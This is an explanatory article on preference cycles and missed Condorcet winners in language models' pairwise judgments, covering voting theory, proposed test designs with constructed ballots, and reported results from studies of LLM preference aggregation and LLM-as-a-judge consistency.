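# Preference cycles and missed Condorcet winners in language models' pairwise judgments

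## What preference cycles and Condorcet winners are

A preference cycle is a set of choices between pairs of options that leads back to its start, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option when a group votes on them two at a time. Both ideas come from the theory of voting, and the second is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on elections in eighteenth-century France. They now matter for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people ask these models to compare things in pairs, sometimes on behalf of a group.

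Suppose a team of five has to pick one of three venues, A, B or C, for an event. Each member ranks the venues. An assistant built on a language model receives the five rankings and judges whether the group prefers A or B, B or C, and A or C. The team acts on these judgments. Such assistants already have difficulty serving several people at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tested 26 models with users whose interests conflicted and found that even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable, though its scenarios concerned instructions, privacy and coordination rather than votes.

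In the venue case, the assistant can fail in two ways. Its three answers may form a cycle, so that no ranking of the venues fits them. Or the answers may fit a ranking, but one that doesn't put first the venue that beats both of the others in the members' own rankings.

### The majority relation and the Condorcet winner

A *ballot* is one person's ranking or rating of the options, which the model receives as input. *Voting Methods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a ranking as transitive and as putting every pair of options in some order. *Transitivity* means that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The *majority relation* shows, for each pair of options, which option is higher on more ballots. A *pairwise judgment* is the model's answer when asked to choose between two options.

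Suppose that three members of the team rank the venues A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other two rank them B, C, A. All five prefer B to C. Three prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A beats B by 3 to 2. A also beats C by 3 to 2. Because A beats both of its rivals, it is the Condorcet winner.

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that gives each option points for its place on every ballot, and the option with the highest total wins. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place none. A gets 2 points from each of three ballots, for a total of 6. B gets 1 point from each of three ballots and 2 from each of the other two, for a total of 7. C gets 1 point from each of two ballots, for a total of 2, so B wins.

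The pairwise counts give the same totals. An option's Borda score equals the number of votes it receives across all of its head-to-head contests, so A has 3 + 3 = 6, B has 2 + 5 = 7 and C has 2 + 0 = 2. Unlike Condorcet's test, which depends only on who wins each contest, the Borda count also depends on the margins, so B's unanimous victory over C more than makes up for its narrow defeat by A.

A voting rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it chooses the Condorcet winner whenever the ballots have one. Neither the Borda count nor any other rule that awards fixed points for places is Condorcet-consistent. Choosing the candidate with the highest average or median rating can also miss the Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which five voters grade three candidates from 0 to 4. Candidate A has the highest average grade, 2.6 against 2.4 for C and 1.8 for B,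 and B has the highest median. But three of the five voters grade C above A, and three grade C above B, so C is the Condorcet winner.

People have long disagreed about whether a group should choose its Condorcet winner, and the answer affects what counts as a failure. The case for choosing it is that it is stable, since no other option can beat it in a head-to-head majority vote. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a paper on how to train AI systems on the conflicting preferences of many people, uses the related argument that a Condorcet winner represents the group and amounts to a consensus choice.

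The best-known case against always electing the Condorcet winner comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, who reworked one of Condorcet's own examples, with 81 voters. A beats B by 41 to 40 and is the Condorcet winner, but B leads the Borda count by 109 to 101. Saari sets aside 33 voters whose ballots form groups that are perfectly symmetrical between the three candidates, arguing that these ballots cancel out and should not affect the result. Among the remaining 48 voters, 28 prefer B to A and 20 prefer A to B. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that no method that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one cancels such groups properly.

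So a model that recommends B to the team of five may have counted the ballots correctly. Its choice departs from majority rule between pairs, but a defender of Borda would say it is the right one. B is harder to defend when the model is asked only whether the group prefers A or B, because C is then not an option and the ballots favour A by 3 to 2. B can come out ahead only if C's position on the ballots enters the comparison. The two members who rank B, C, A place C between the other two, so each gives B a 2-point lead over A, for a total of 4. The three members who prefer A each give it a 1-point lead over B, for a total of 3.

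### Tournaments and Condorcet's paradox

When the number of ballots is odd and nobody ranks two options equal, every pair has exactly one winner. The complete set of results is then a *tournament*, as in a sports league where every team plays every other once and no match ends in a draw. A model's pairwise judgments also form a tournament if the model has judged every pair once, so the ballots' tournament and the model's can be compared pair by pair.

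A tournament without cycles is a ranking. A tournament with a cycle of any length always contains a cycle of three options. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, call three such options a *circular triad* and describe it as the smallest unit of intransitivity. To see why a longer cycle must contain a triad, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Either A or C must also beat the other. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same step shortens any cycle of more than three options, so repeating it eventually produces a triad.

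A cycle in a model's answers does not necessarily mean the model is confused. Condorcet found that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are transitive. For example, three voters might rank the options A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. The first and third voters place A above B, the first and second place B above C, and the second and third place C above A, each a majority of 2 to 1. No option beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner.

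If a model receives these three ballots and answers A over B, B over C and C over A, its answers match the majority on every pair. Any ranking without a cycle goes against a majority on at least one pair. The model may have good reason to give such a ranking, since a group that must act needs some way to break the cycle, but the ranking doesn't follow from the ballots alone.

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proves that simple majority voting among people with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of pairwise results. In tournament terms, every tournament is the majority relation of some set of ballots.

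The proof constructs two voters for each pair of options. Suppose A beats B in the target pattern, and the remaining options are C, D and E. One voter ranks A, B, C, D, E, and the other ranks E, D, C, A, B. Both place A above B, but they disagree on every other pair, so together they give A a two-vote lead over B and leave all other pairs tied. Repeating this for each pair produces the whole pattern, because the voters added for one pair don't change the result for any other.

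With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the recipe needs *n*(*n* − 1) voters, or 20 for five options. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) credits Richard Stearns with a later proof, from 1959, that *n* + 2 voters are enough, or seven for five options.

Very small groups of voters cannot produce every tournament when there are many options. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven options, but not every tournament on eight. It also shows that five voters can produce every tournament on up to twelve options, but not every tournament on 22. If an assistant helps five people choose among a handful of venues, any pattern of answers it gives, cyclic or not, could therefore match the majority preferences of some panel of five. An evaluator cannot tell from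 the answers alone whether the model went wrong, and has to compute the majority relation from the ballots and compare the two.

Cycles cause a practical problem even when they are correct, because the final choice can depend on the order of comparison. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever option is left out of the first comparison wins. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. Pokharel and colleagues also object on grounds of fairness when a model ranks people for scarce housing or emergency care, because a person's place in the queue then depends on how the procedure happens to break the cycles.

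### Two separate failures

A model can cycle without missing the Condorcet winner, or miss the winner without cycling. The first case needs more than three options, because if a model puts A over both B and C, only one pair remains, and one pair cannot form a cycle. Suppose the team of five adds a fourth venue, D, which every member ranks directly below C. Three members now rank the venues A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, C, D, A. A is still the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 3 to 2, and all five members rank B over C over D. The Borda totals are 12 for B, 9 for A, 7 for C and 2 for D.

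| | Transitive judgments | Judgments with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds the Condorcet winner** | A over B, C and D; B over C and D; C over D. This matches the ballots on every pair. | A over B, C and D; but B over C, C over D and D over B. |
| **Misses the Condorcet winner** | B over A, C and D; A over C and D; C over D. This is the order of the Borda totals. | A over B, B over C and C over A; all three over D. |

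A test that only counts cycles would miss the error of the model that follows Borda totals, which overrules a majority without producing a cycle. Checking only the winning option would miss the cycle among B, C and D in the model that finds A. That cycle is harmless if the team wants one venue, but not if it wants a ranked list, say because A might be fully booked.

The cycle among the losers counts as an error here because the ballots contain no such cycle, but other ballots could. If three voters rank the options A, B, C, D, then A, C, D, B, then A, D, B, C, everyone puts A first, but majorities prefer B to C, C to D and D to B. A model that repeats this cycle again reflects its input correctly. When the ballots have no Condorcet winner, as in Condorcet's three-voter case, the lower row of the table does not apply because there is no winner for the model to miss.

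### Whose preferences a model is judging

Researchers ask language models three kinds of pairwise questions: which option the model itself would choose, which of two texts is better, and which option a group of people wants. A cycle means something different in each case, and most of the evidence concerns the first two.

Researchers study a model's own preferences by giving it forced choices and recording what it picks. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), 23 models choose between states of the world. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests for transitivity in economic choices, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does so with moral vignettes. These experiments have no ballots and no correct answers, so a cycle shows only that a single ranking cannot account for the choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*,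 Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) use "preferences" to mean behaviour that looks as if an ordering had produced it, and make no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

Voting terms have a different meaning in this work. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) examines how models choose between hypothetical patients and lists a "Condorcet winner" for each model, meaning the patient profile that wins the model's own pairwise choices. Nobody has voted, and the label does not show whether the model could find the winner in a set of ballots.

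Developers who want to compare two chatbots often have a third model read both answers to a question and name the better one, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found cycles in these verdicts, so a chatbot's rank could change depending on which rival was used as the baseline. A true order of quality may exist, but there is no answer key that records it. Chawla and colleagues also asked models which of two American cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. These questions have factual answers, so a cycle means that at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

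A judgment about what a group wants differs from both, because the ballots determine what the majority prefers on each pair and anyone can check the model's answers against them. Similar research on recommender systems does not use pairwise questions. Upadhyay, in *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, tests transitivity in recommendations built from film ratings, not in verdicts on a set of ballots. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four fairly small models the ratings of four fictitious users for 25, 50 or 75 items and asked for a top ten. Three of the models produced lists that came closest to those obtained by adding up the ratings. Adding up ratings is a transitive rule that can pass over a Condorcet winner, as in the lower left of the table. The study compared the lists with four aggregation rules, none of them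 Condorcet-consistent, so it does not show how often the models passed over a Condorcet winner.

More recent models also lack a common rule. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three of them two users' ratings of five options. The option with the highest total rating always differed from the option whose lower rating was highest. When the instructions said which of these two rules to use, the models applied it without error in 1,500 trials, so inability to compute cannot explain why their choices differed when the instructions named neither rule. Without a named rule, and with synthetic ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the highest total in 95.5% of the cases where it committed to an option, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 59.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 43.9%.

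However, Du's conflict cases cannot show whether the models favour Condorcet winners, because none of the cases has one. With two voters, one option beats another only if at least one voter rates it higher and neither rates it lower. No option can beat the one with the highest total this way, because it would then have a higher total itself. The option with the highest total is not a Condorcet winner either, because it draws with its rival, one vote each. Testing whether models favour Condorcet winners requires more than two voters, and ballots chosen so that the Condorcet winner and the option with the highest total are different.

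## Testing whether a model finds the Condorcet winner in given ballots

In this test, an evaluator writes a set of ballots, computes the majority relation from them, asks the model about every pair of options, and compares its answers with the majority relation. The model has found the Condorcet winner if it chooses that option over each of its rivals. The remaining pairs show whether the model's answers also match the majority relation among the losing options.

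Requiring a model to get all of the winner's pairs right is stricter than asking it to choose the winner from a list. With four options, a model that guesses will choose the winner from a list one time in four, but it will get all three of the winner's pairs right only one time in eight. With five options, a model that judges each pair correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will miss the winner about a third of the time. However, a single choice from a list cannot show a cycle.

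The evaluator should ask each question in a new conversation, because a model can make its answers consistent with earlier ones in the same conversation. The evaluator should also repeat each question and present the options in both orders. When Du sent the same prompt twice, the recommended option changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10.0% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 20.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Scoring needs some care when the ballots have no Condorcet winner. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), a study of neural networks as voting rules, marks each property of a rule as satisfied, violated or not applicable on a given set of ballots. The score is the fraction of applicable sets on which the rule satisfies the property. Under this method, ballots without a Condorcet winner do not affect the rate at which a model finds one.

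### Five classes of ballots

Random ballots may be a weak test, because different voting rules often choose the same option. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that some rules that fail the Condorcet criterion may do so only in a few unrealistic cases. A model that adds up Borda points could therefore pass a long test on random ballots. Evaluators can avoid this by constructing ballots on which the rules disagree, though the failure rate on such ballots doesn't measure how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

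Five classes of ballots cover the main possibilities. In the table, "3 × A B C" means that three people rank A first, B second and C third.

| Class | Example ballots | Majority relation | Borda totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 5 × A B C | A over B, A over C and B over C, all 5 to 0 | A 10, B 5, C 0 |
| Condorcet winner also wins on Borda | 3 × A B C, 2 × B A C | A over B 3 to 2; A and B over C 5 to 0 | A 8, B 7, C 0 |
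| Condorcet winner loses on Borda | 3 × A B C, 2 × B C A | A over B 3 to 2; A over C 3 to 2; B over C 5 to 0 | B 7, A 6, C 2 |
| Winner above a cycle of losers | A B C D, A C D B, A D B C, B C D A, C D B A | A over each rival 3 to 2; B over C 3 to 2; C over D 4 to 1; D over B 3 to 2 | A 9, C 8, B 7, D 6 |
| No Condorcet winner | A B C, B C A, C A B | A over B, B over C and C over A, all 2 to 1 | 3 each |

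Unanimous ballots serve as a control because majority rule, the Borda count and the sum of ratings all give the same answers. A model that gets these pairs wrong has misread the ballots, confused the labels or favoured a position in the prompt. Refusals should be recorded separately. Du ran a similar control in which two users gave their highest rating to the same option. Du told the models not to decide how to trade off the users' preferences, but this case required no trade-off. GPT-5.6 Sol recommended the shared favourite every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5% of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in only 82.8%.

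The second and third classes are most useful together. The third is the venue example from the previous section and differs from the second only in where two of the five people rank C. In both, three people prefer A to B and two prefer B to A. A model that chooses A on the second set and B on the third has changed its answer because of C, an option the question did not mention. If it chooses B on both sets, its answers fit neither majority rule nor Borda and probably have another cause.

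The third class has a weakness as a test case because three of the five people rank its Condorcet winner, A, first. A model that looks only at first places would therefore choose A. Nine ballots remove this shortcut: three rank the options A, B, C; two rank them B, A, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats both B and C by 5 to 4. But B has four first places to A's three and leads the Borda count by 11 to 10, so a model has a reason to choose A only if it compares A and B ballot by ballot.

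With three options and three ballots, a Condorcet winner A can tie with a rival B on Borda count but cannot lose to it. The two people who prefer A to B each give A a lead of at least one point, and the third can give B a lead of at most two. A can lose outright with three options only if there are at least five ballots. With four options, three ballots are enough, since one person can rank B first and A last and so give B a lead of three points.

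In the fourth class, the same option wins under both majority rule and Borda, but the majority preferences among the other three form a cycle. This shows whether the model judges each pair separately or forms a ranking first. For instance, a model that ranks by Borda points puts C above B and B above D, so it contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs among B, C and D.

The last class is Condorcet's three-voter cycle, which has no winner. If the model gives a ranking instead of reporting the cycle, the evaluator can swap the labels to check where the ranking came from. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A gives the same three ballots in a different order, so nothing in the ballots favors one label over another. A model that keeps putting A first is responding to the label or to its place in the prompt.

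### What the model sees and which question it answers

An evaluator can show the model complete ballots or only how each ballot ranks the two options being compared. Without C, the second and third classes become identical, with three people ranking A above B and two ranking B above A. Borda then agrees with the majority, since each ballot gives one point to the option it ranks higher. A model that chooses B here has misread or miscounted the ballots. If it chooses A from these shortened ballots but B from the complete ones, including C changed its choice.

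Rankings suit this test because they determine the majority preference between each pair of options without directly showing how strongly anyone feels. Ratings also show strength of feeling. Suppose three people rate A 6 and B 5, while two people rate A 0 and B 10. The majority prefers A, but B has the higher total, 35 to 18, even with only two options. Ratings therefore suit a different test, which compares counting people with adding up their satisfaction. Ballots that only approve or reject each option are also unsuitable here, as explained below.

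Free text is closer to how people tell an assistant what they want, but it adds a source of error. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested six open-weight models as judges of two responses on five criteria. In some cases, one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When the prompt listed which response won each criterion, all six models picked the better response every time. When the prompt contained the responses themselves, accuracy fell to between 44.6% and 75.3%. The models then had to grade the responses as well as combine the grades, so the drop probably overstates how hard it is to read a stated preference. An evaluator who wants free text can choose each person's ranking first and write a message to fit it, so that the majority relation is known.

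The wording of the question determines which answer is correct. "Which of these two do more people prefer?" is about the majority, so the ballots determine the answer. "Which of these two is best for the group?" doesn't specify a standard, so a model can answer it by counting people, by adding up points or ratings, or by protecting whoever would be worst off. "Does the group prefer A or B?" is less open but still ambiguous, because people use the phrase both for a majority and for some broader kind of agreement.

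A prompt's wording can change which rule a model follows even when it names no rule. Du compared a plain request for a joint recommendation with one that authorised the model to choose a reasonable way of combining the two users' preferences and to explain it briefly. On the synthetic ratings, the share of choices that matched the highest total fell by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose by 22 for Qwen 3.6 Plus and by 9 for Claude Sonnet 5. An evaluator who asks only what is best for the group therefore measures the effect of one prompt. Asking both the majority question and the open question about the same ballots is more informative, because it tests whether the model can find the Condorcet winner and whether it chooses that option when the prompt names no rule.

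### Checking the count

A model may choose B over A because it has miscounted the ballots or because it has applied a rule other than majority. The evaluator can tell which by asking how many of the five ballots place A above B. This question also needs its own conversation, since a model that has just counted a majority may be more likely to choose the option the majority prefers.

If the model reports that two ballots favour A when three do, it has probably misread the ballots. If it reports three and then chooses B as the best option for the group, it can count the majority but has probably used another standard to choose. If it reports three but answers that more people prefer B, it has contradicted its own count, which a different voting rule cannot explain.

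A model that can tally the ballots correctly may not have done so when it chose. It might count carefully when asked for a number but skim the ballots when asked for a recommendation. Du's control, in which the models made no errors when told which rule to apply, has the same limitation. A further check is whether the model chooses B more often on ballots it tallies incorrectly. If it chooses B just as often on ballots it tallies correctly, miscounting is a poor explanation.

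*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) shows why such controls matter. It gave people and language models three equally large groups and three proposals, with numbers for how much each proposal would benefit each group, and asked which proposal was the "best compromise". In some cases the proposal with the largest sum of benefits differed from the one with the largest product, which favours a more even distribution. GPT-4 chose the largest product more often than the largest sum, as people did. In other cases one proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, so GPT-4 should have chosen it under either rule. But on scenarios built from just three values (1, 51 and 101), it did so more often than chance only when the prompt described how to calculate the product. On scenarios with values from the whole range between 1 and 101, it did so more often than chance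 under every prompt. Its apparent preference for the product on the simpler scenarios is therefore weak evidence that it followed that rule.

Asking a model how it decided can't replace these controls, because its explanation may not match its choices. Waterschoot and colleagues compared models' explanations with the top-ten lists they recommended for groups of four. Llama 3.1's explanations mentioned averaging the ratings 21.4% of the time with 25 items and 73.8% of the time with 75. Averaging gives the same order as adding up the ratings when everyone rates every item, but the lists' agreement with that order fell from 0.92 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

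### Experiments in which models combine supplied preferences

Nobody appears to have published a test that gives a model people's ballots, asks it about every pair of options and scores whether it finds the Condorcet winner. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* leaves the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Most existing experiments have the model choose one option from a list and compare its choice with the results of voting rules that are not Condorcet-consistent.

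Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, ran one of the larger tests. They generated 1,000 fictitious groups of two, four or eight people, with random ratings for 5, 10, 25 or 50 items. The prompt described one of four rules (highest total, most ratings above a threshold, highest minimum rating or highest single rating), and the model had to return the item that the rule selects. Accuracy was 0.56 for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, 0.73 for Mistral and 0.83 for Phi-4, all fairly small models that can run on a local computer.

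These figures are somewhat generous because, when several items tied, an answer counted as correct if it included any of them. This favors models that return long lists. Mistral returned 3.80 items on average, while the rules selected 2.87, so part of its score may come from naming too many items.

The number of ratings made a large difference. Phi-4 was nearly perfect on groups with up to 80 ratings, but all four models got worse from 100 ratings onward. With 200 ratings, Phi-4 scored 0.53 when the prompt listed the ratings item by item and 0.24 when it listed them person by person. The item-by-item layout puts the numbers used for each total next to each other. Nobody has shown that this layout would also help models compare two options ballot by ballot, which is a different task.

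Five people rating three venues produce only 15 ratings, well within the range that Phi-4 handled. A missed Condorcet winner on ballots of this size would be hard to attribute to the amount of data, at least for a model as capable as Phi-4. Larger tests would need a tally control at each size. Solved examples in the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy from 0.57 to 0.85 on groups with 50 items. However, they would spoil a test of which rule a model follows by default, because each example would reveal the intended rule.

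In Du's experiment, models also choose one option from a list, but the models are stronger and the main conditions don't name a rule. The rule GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to follow depended on the input. On synthetic ratings, it nearly always chose the option with the highest total. On real film ratings from MovieLens users, given on a scale of half a star to five stars, it did so in only 55.6% of its recommendations. In the rest, it almost always chose the option whose lower rating was highest.

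The scenarios in *Intuitions of Compromise* have three groups, so they can have a Condorcet winner, although Moore and colleagues compare the choices with other rules. In their sample scenario, the first proposal saves the three groups 51, 1 and 1 dollars per medical visit, the second saves them 1, 101 and 101, and the third saves them 51 each. Two of the three equally large groups prefer the second proposal to each of the others, so it is the Condorcet winner. It also has the largest sum, but the third proposal has the largest product. GPT-4 and most people tended to follow the product when the rules disagreed, which here would mean passing over the Condorcet winner. Since the question asked for the best compromise, choosing the third proposal is hardly a mistake.

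*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) comes closer to real ballots. In one of its experiments, a GPT model selected one statement from 20 or from 100 on behalf of 20 voters. Some versions of the prompt included every voter's ranking of the statements. Including the rankings slightly worsened the results, and a voting rule designed for the task outperformed the model with every version of the prompt. The experiment scored the statements on a criterion other than Condorcet's, so its results cannot show how often the model picked a Condorcet winner. They do suggest that a model given complete rankings may make little use of them.

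In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), the model plays one voter who knows everyone else's ballot and must fill in its own, rather than being asked to name the Condorcet winner. One of the voting rules gives an option a point for each pairwise majority it wins and half a point for each tie. This rule is Condorcet-consistent, meaning that a Condorcet winner always comes first, because it alone wins every pair. A model that votes well under this rule has probably worked out some of the majority relation, but a model could also read the ballots correctly and still vote badly because it misjudges the interests of the voter it plays.

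Unlike the other studies, Pan and colleagues asked models for pairwise judgments based on something like a set of votes. In place of votes, their test used five criteria, on each of which one response was better or the two were equal. The prompt allowed the model to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, the model had to call the comparison undetermined, and the prompt prohibited majority voting. Six open-weight models with reasoning switched off still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts.

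To remove choices that depended on position, Pan and colleagues swapped the two responses and kept only the cases in which a model chose the same response both times. There were 577 such cases across the models, some on the same conflicts, and in every one the model chose the response that won more criteria. In the 518 conflicts where each response won equally many, no model made a stable choice. The models seem to have a habit of counting criteria as votes, strong enough to override an instruction. Reasoning first seems to weaken this habit. With reasoning switched on, three models broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments.

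But the test cannot distinguish majority rule from adding up points, because each response either passes or fails each criterion. A criterion favours response A over response B when A passes it and B fails, so A's lead in criteria equals the number it passes minus the number B passes. The majority relation therefore matches the order of the totals and cannot contain a cycle. The same is true of ballots on which people only approve or reject options, so these ballots can belong only to the first two of the table's five classes.

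Models know much of the theory. Peters (2026), in *Social Choice Quiz Results*, gave a range of models 25 multiple-choice questions on voting and fair division and recorded 11 sets of answers. The best score was 20 out of 25, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 11 said that Borda satisfies the Condorcet criterion. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Mistral model accepted that a Condorcet-consistent rule could also choose the Borda winner whenever there is only one, which is wrong because no rule can do both on the third class of ballots. Knowing that two rules can disagree helps explain a recommendation, but the quiz did not include recommending something to a group.

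### Whether missing the Condorcet winner is an error

A critic can object that the test treats one contested theory of voting as the correct one. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes that even specialists in voting theory have not agreed on the best rule. If they disagree, a model's choice of B in the third class favors one side of an unresolved dispute.

A theorem supports the objection. A rule is *population-consistent* if, whenever some options win in both of two groups, exactly those options win when the groups are merged. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) cites Young and Levenglick's 1978 proof that no rule that selects a set of winners can be both population-consistent and Condorcet-consistent.

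The nine ballots described earlier show why, for any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike. Six of the ballots are two copies of Condorcet's cycle (A B C, B C A and C A B). These are symmetrical between the options, so the rule must declare a three-way tie. The other three ballots are one A B C and two B A C. Among these, B beats A by 2 to 1 and C by 3 to 0, so a Condorcet-consistent rule chooses B. Since B is the only option that wins in both groups, population-consistency requires the rule to choose B from all nine ballots. But A beats both rivals by 5 to 4 in the full set, so Condorcet-consistency requires A.

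Borda chooses B in the merged group and satisfies population-consistency. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* also cites Young's proof that, among rules that treat options alike and do not react abruptly to tiny changes in the vote shares, only those that award points for places satisfy population-consistency. Someone who thinks a merged group should choose the option that both groups chose separately therefore has a principled reason to accept a rule that sometimes passes over the Condorcet winner.

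People often do the same when they choose for others. In an experiment described in *The Will of the People*, participants made decisions for groups they did not belong to, such as how to assign tasks to workers, and saw only how the members ranked the options. *Interpreting the Will of the People* reports that few participants followed the majority and that rules promoting compromise were common. Participants treated the rankings as evidence of how strongly members felt, so they thought a member sacrificed more by getting their last choice than by getting their second. A language model that prefers B in the venue case, where A is the last choice of two people, may be choosing as most people would.

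The objection succeeds against any evaluator who asks what is best for the group and marks B as wrong. For that question, the test only identifies which rule the model's choices resemble. For example, it can show that a model follows the majority when the other options are irrelevant and Borda when they are relevant. This matters because a group that wants majority rule should not use an assistant that applies another rule without saying so.

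The objection does not apply when the question was which option more people prefer. Answering B then misreports the ballots, as a defender of Borda would agree.

Users often don't name a rule, and models seldom raise the matter. When the users in Du's conflict cases left open how to combine their preferences, the three models went straight to a recommendation in 93.3% to 97.9% of cases. The models almost always set out which option each approach would favour and asked which approach to use when the users said that the model should not choose the approach for them.

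## Counting cycles and the rates found so far

Once a model has judged every pair of options, an evaluator can count the three-option cycles using only the number of comparisons each option won. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published this method in 1940, in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, as a check on the reliability of human judges.

### The number of circular triads

In any three options without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. An option with *w* wins beats both of the others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 groups of three, one for each pair of options it defeated. Adding up these numbers gives the groups without a cycle, and the remaining groups are circular triads. If C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to pick three options from *n*, and C(*w*, 2) is the number of ways to pick two from *w*, then

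circular triads = C(*n*, 3) − the sum of C(*w*, 2) over all options.

Suppose a model compares five venues. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The win counts for A through E are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Five venues make ten groups of three. A beats both of the others in six groups, B in one and C in one, which leaves 10 − 8 = 2 circular triads, B, C, E and B, D, E.

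The number of circular triads is highest when wins are spread as evenly as possible across the options. The maximum is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 for an odd number of options and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 for an even number, so five options can have at most five circular triads. Kendall and Babington Smith's *coefficient of consistency* is 1 minus the number of circular triads divided by this maximum. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many circular triads as possible. Here, with two circular triads out of a possible five, it is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

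A beats every rival, so it is in neither of the two cycles. The coefficient of 0.6 is therefore no reason to doubt that A is the model's first choice. Both cycles come from one answer, the choice of E over B. If the model had chosen B, its answers would fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E.

More generally, when a model's answers fit a ranking except on one pair, that pair forms a circular triad with each option ranked between its two members. Choosing E over A would have created three circular triads. If the model had instead chosen C over B, its answers would have fit the ranking A, C, B, D, E, with no circular triads. The count therefore depends on both how many answers are out of line and how far apart the reversed options are in the ranking.

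### Why the rate alone can mislead

Three comparisons have eight possible combinations of results, two of which are cycles. A model that flipped a coin for every answer would therefore produce a cycle in 25% of groups of three. A rate of 12% is about half of what random answers would give.

The coefficient of consistency expected from chance depends on the number of options. From the formulas that Pokharel and colleagues derive, coin flips give an average coefficient of 0.75 for three options, 0.5 for five and about 0.09 for thirty. The 0.6 in the venue example is weak evidence that the model was doing more than guessing, because coin flips produce two or fewer circular triads among five options 47% of the time. With thirty options, a coefficient of 0.6 would be far above chance.

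The cycle rate also depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, and the language model judges each pair independently. A cycle appears if it reverses only A and C, or if it reverses both of the other pairs but not A and C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, the chance of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their scores. If the options' scores are evenly spaced and the language model reverses neighbours 40% of the time, it reverses A and C about 31% of the time and produces a cycle 22% of the time. If the scores are further apart, so that it reverses neighbours 10% of the time and A and C about 1% of the time, it produces a cycle 2% of the time.

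An evaluator can therefore lower the rate by choosing options that are easy to tell apart or by adding options at the ends of the scale. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, with evenly spaced options, the expected number of cycles grows in proportion to the number of options, while the number of groups of three grows with the cube of the number of options.

*Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) points out that Kendall and Babington Smith's count assumes there are no ties. Allowing ties adds five types of triad, some of which are inconsistent, as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. With four options, at most two of the four groups of three can be inconsistent if there are no ties, but all four can be if ties are allowed. If a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely for each pair, 14 of the 27 possible combinations in a triad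 are inconsistent, so the chance baseline is 52% instead of 25%.

Inconsistencies with ties are also easier to excuse, because they have a possible explanation that strict cycles lack. Small differences that go unnoticed separately can add up to a noticeable one. For example, someone may be unable to taste the difference between coffee with one spoon of sugar and with two, or between two spoons and three, and still prefer one spoon to three.

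### Cycles in judgments of text

Xu and colleagues made some of the most detailed measurements, though with two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard set of user requests. The chatbots were grouped into four trios, ranging from one whose members differed widely in overall performance to one whose members performed similarly. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the probability it gave each answer across the four comparisons. They treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

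GPT-4-Turbo judged inconsistently on 3.98% of the instructions for the most widely spaced trio and 8.45% for the closest. Most of these inconsistencies involved ties. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band and counted any average above 0.5 as a win, the rates fell to 0.25% and 2.86%.

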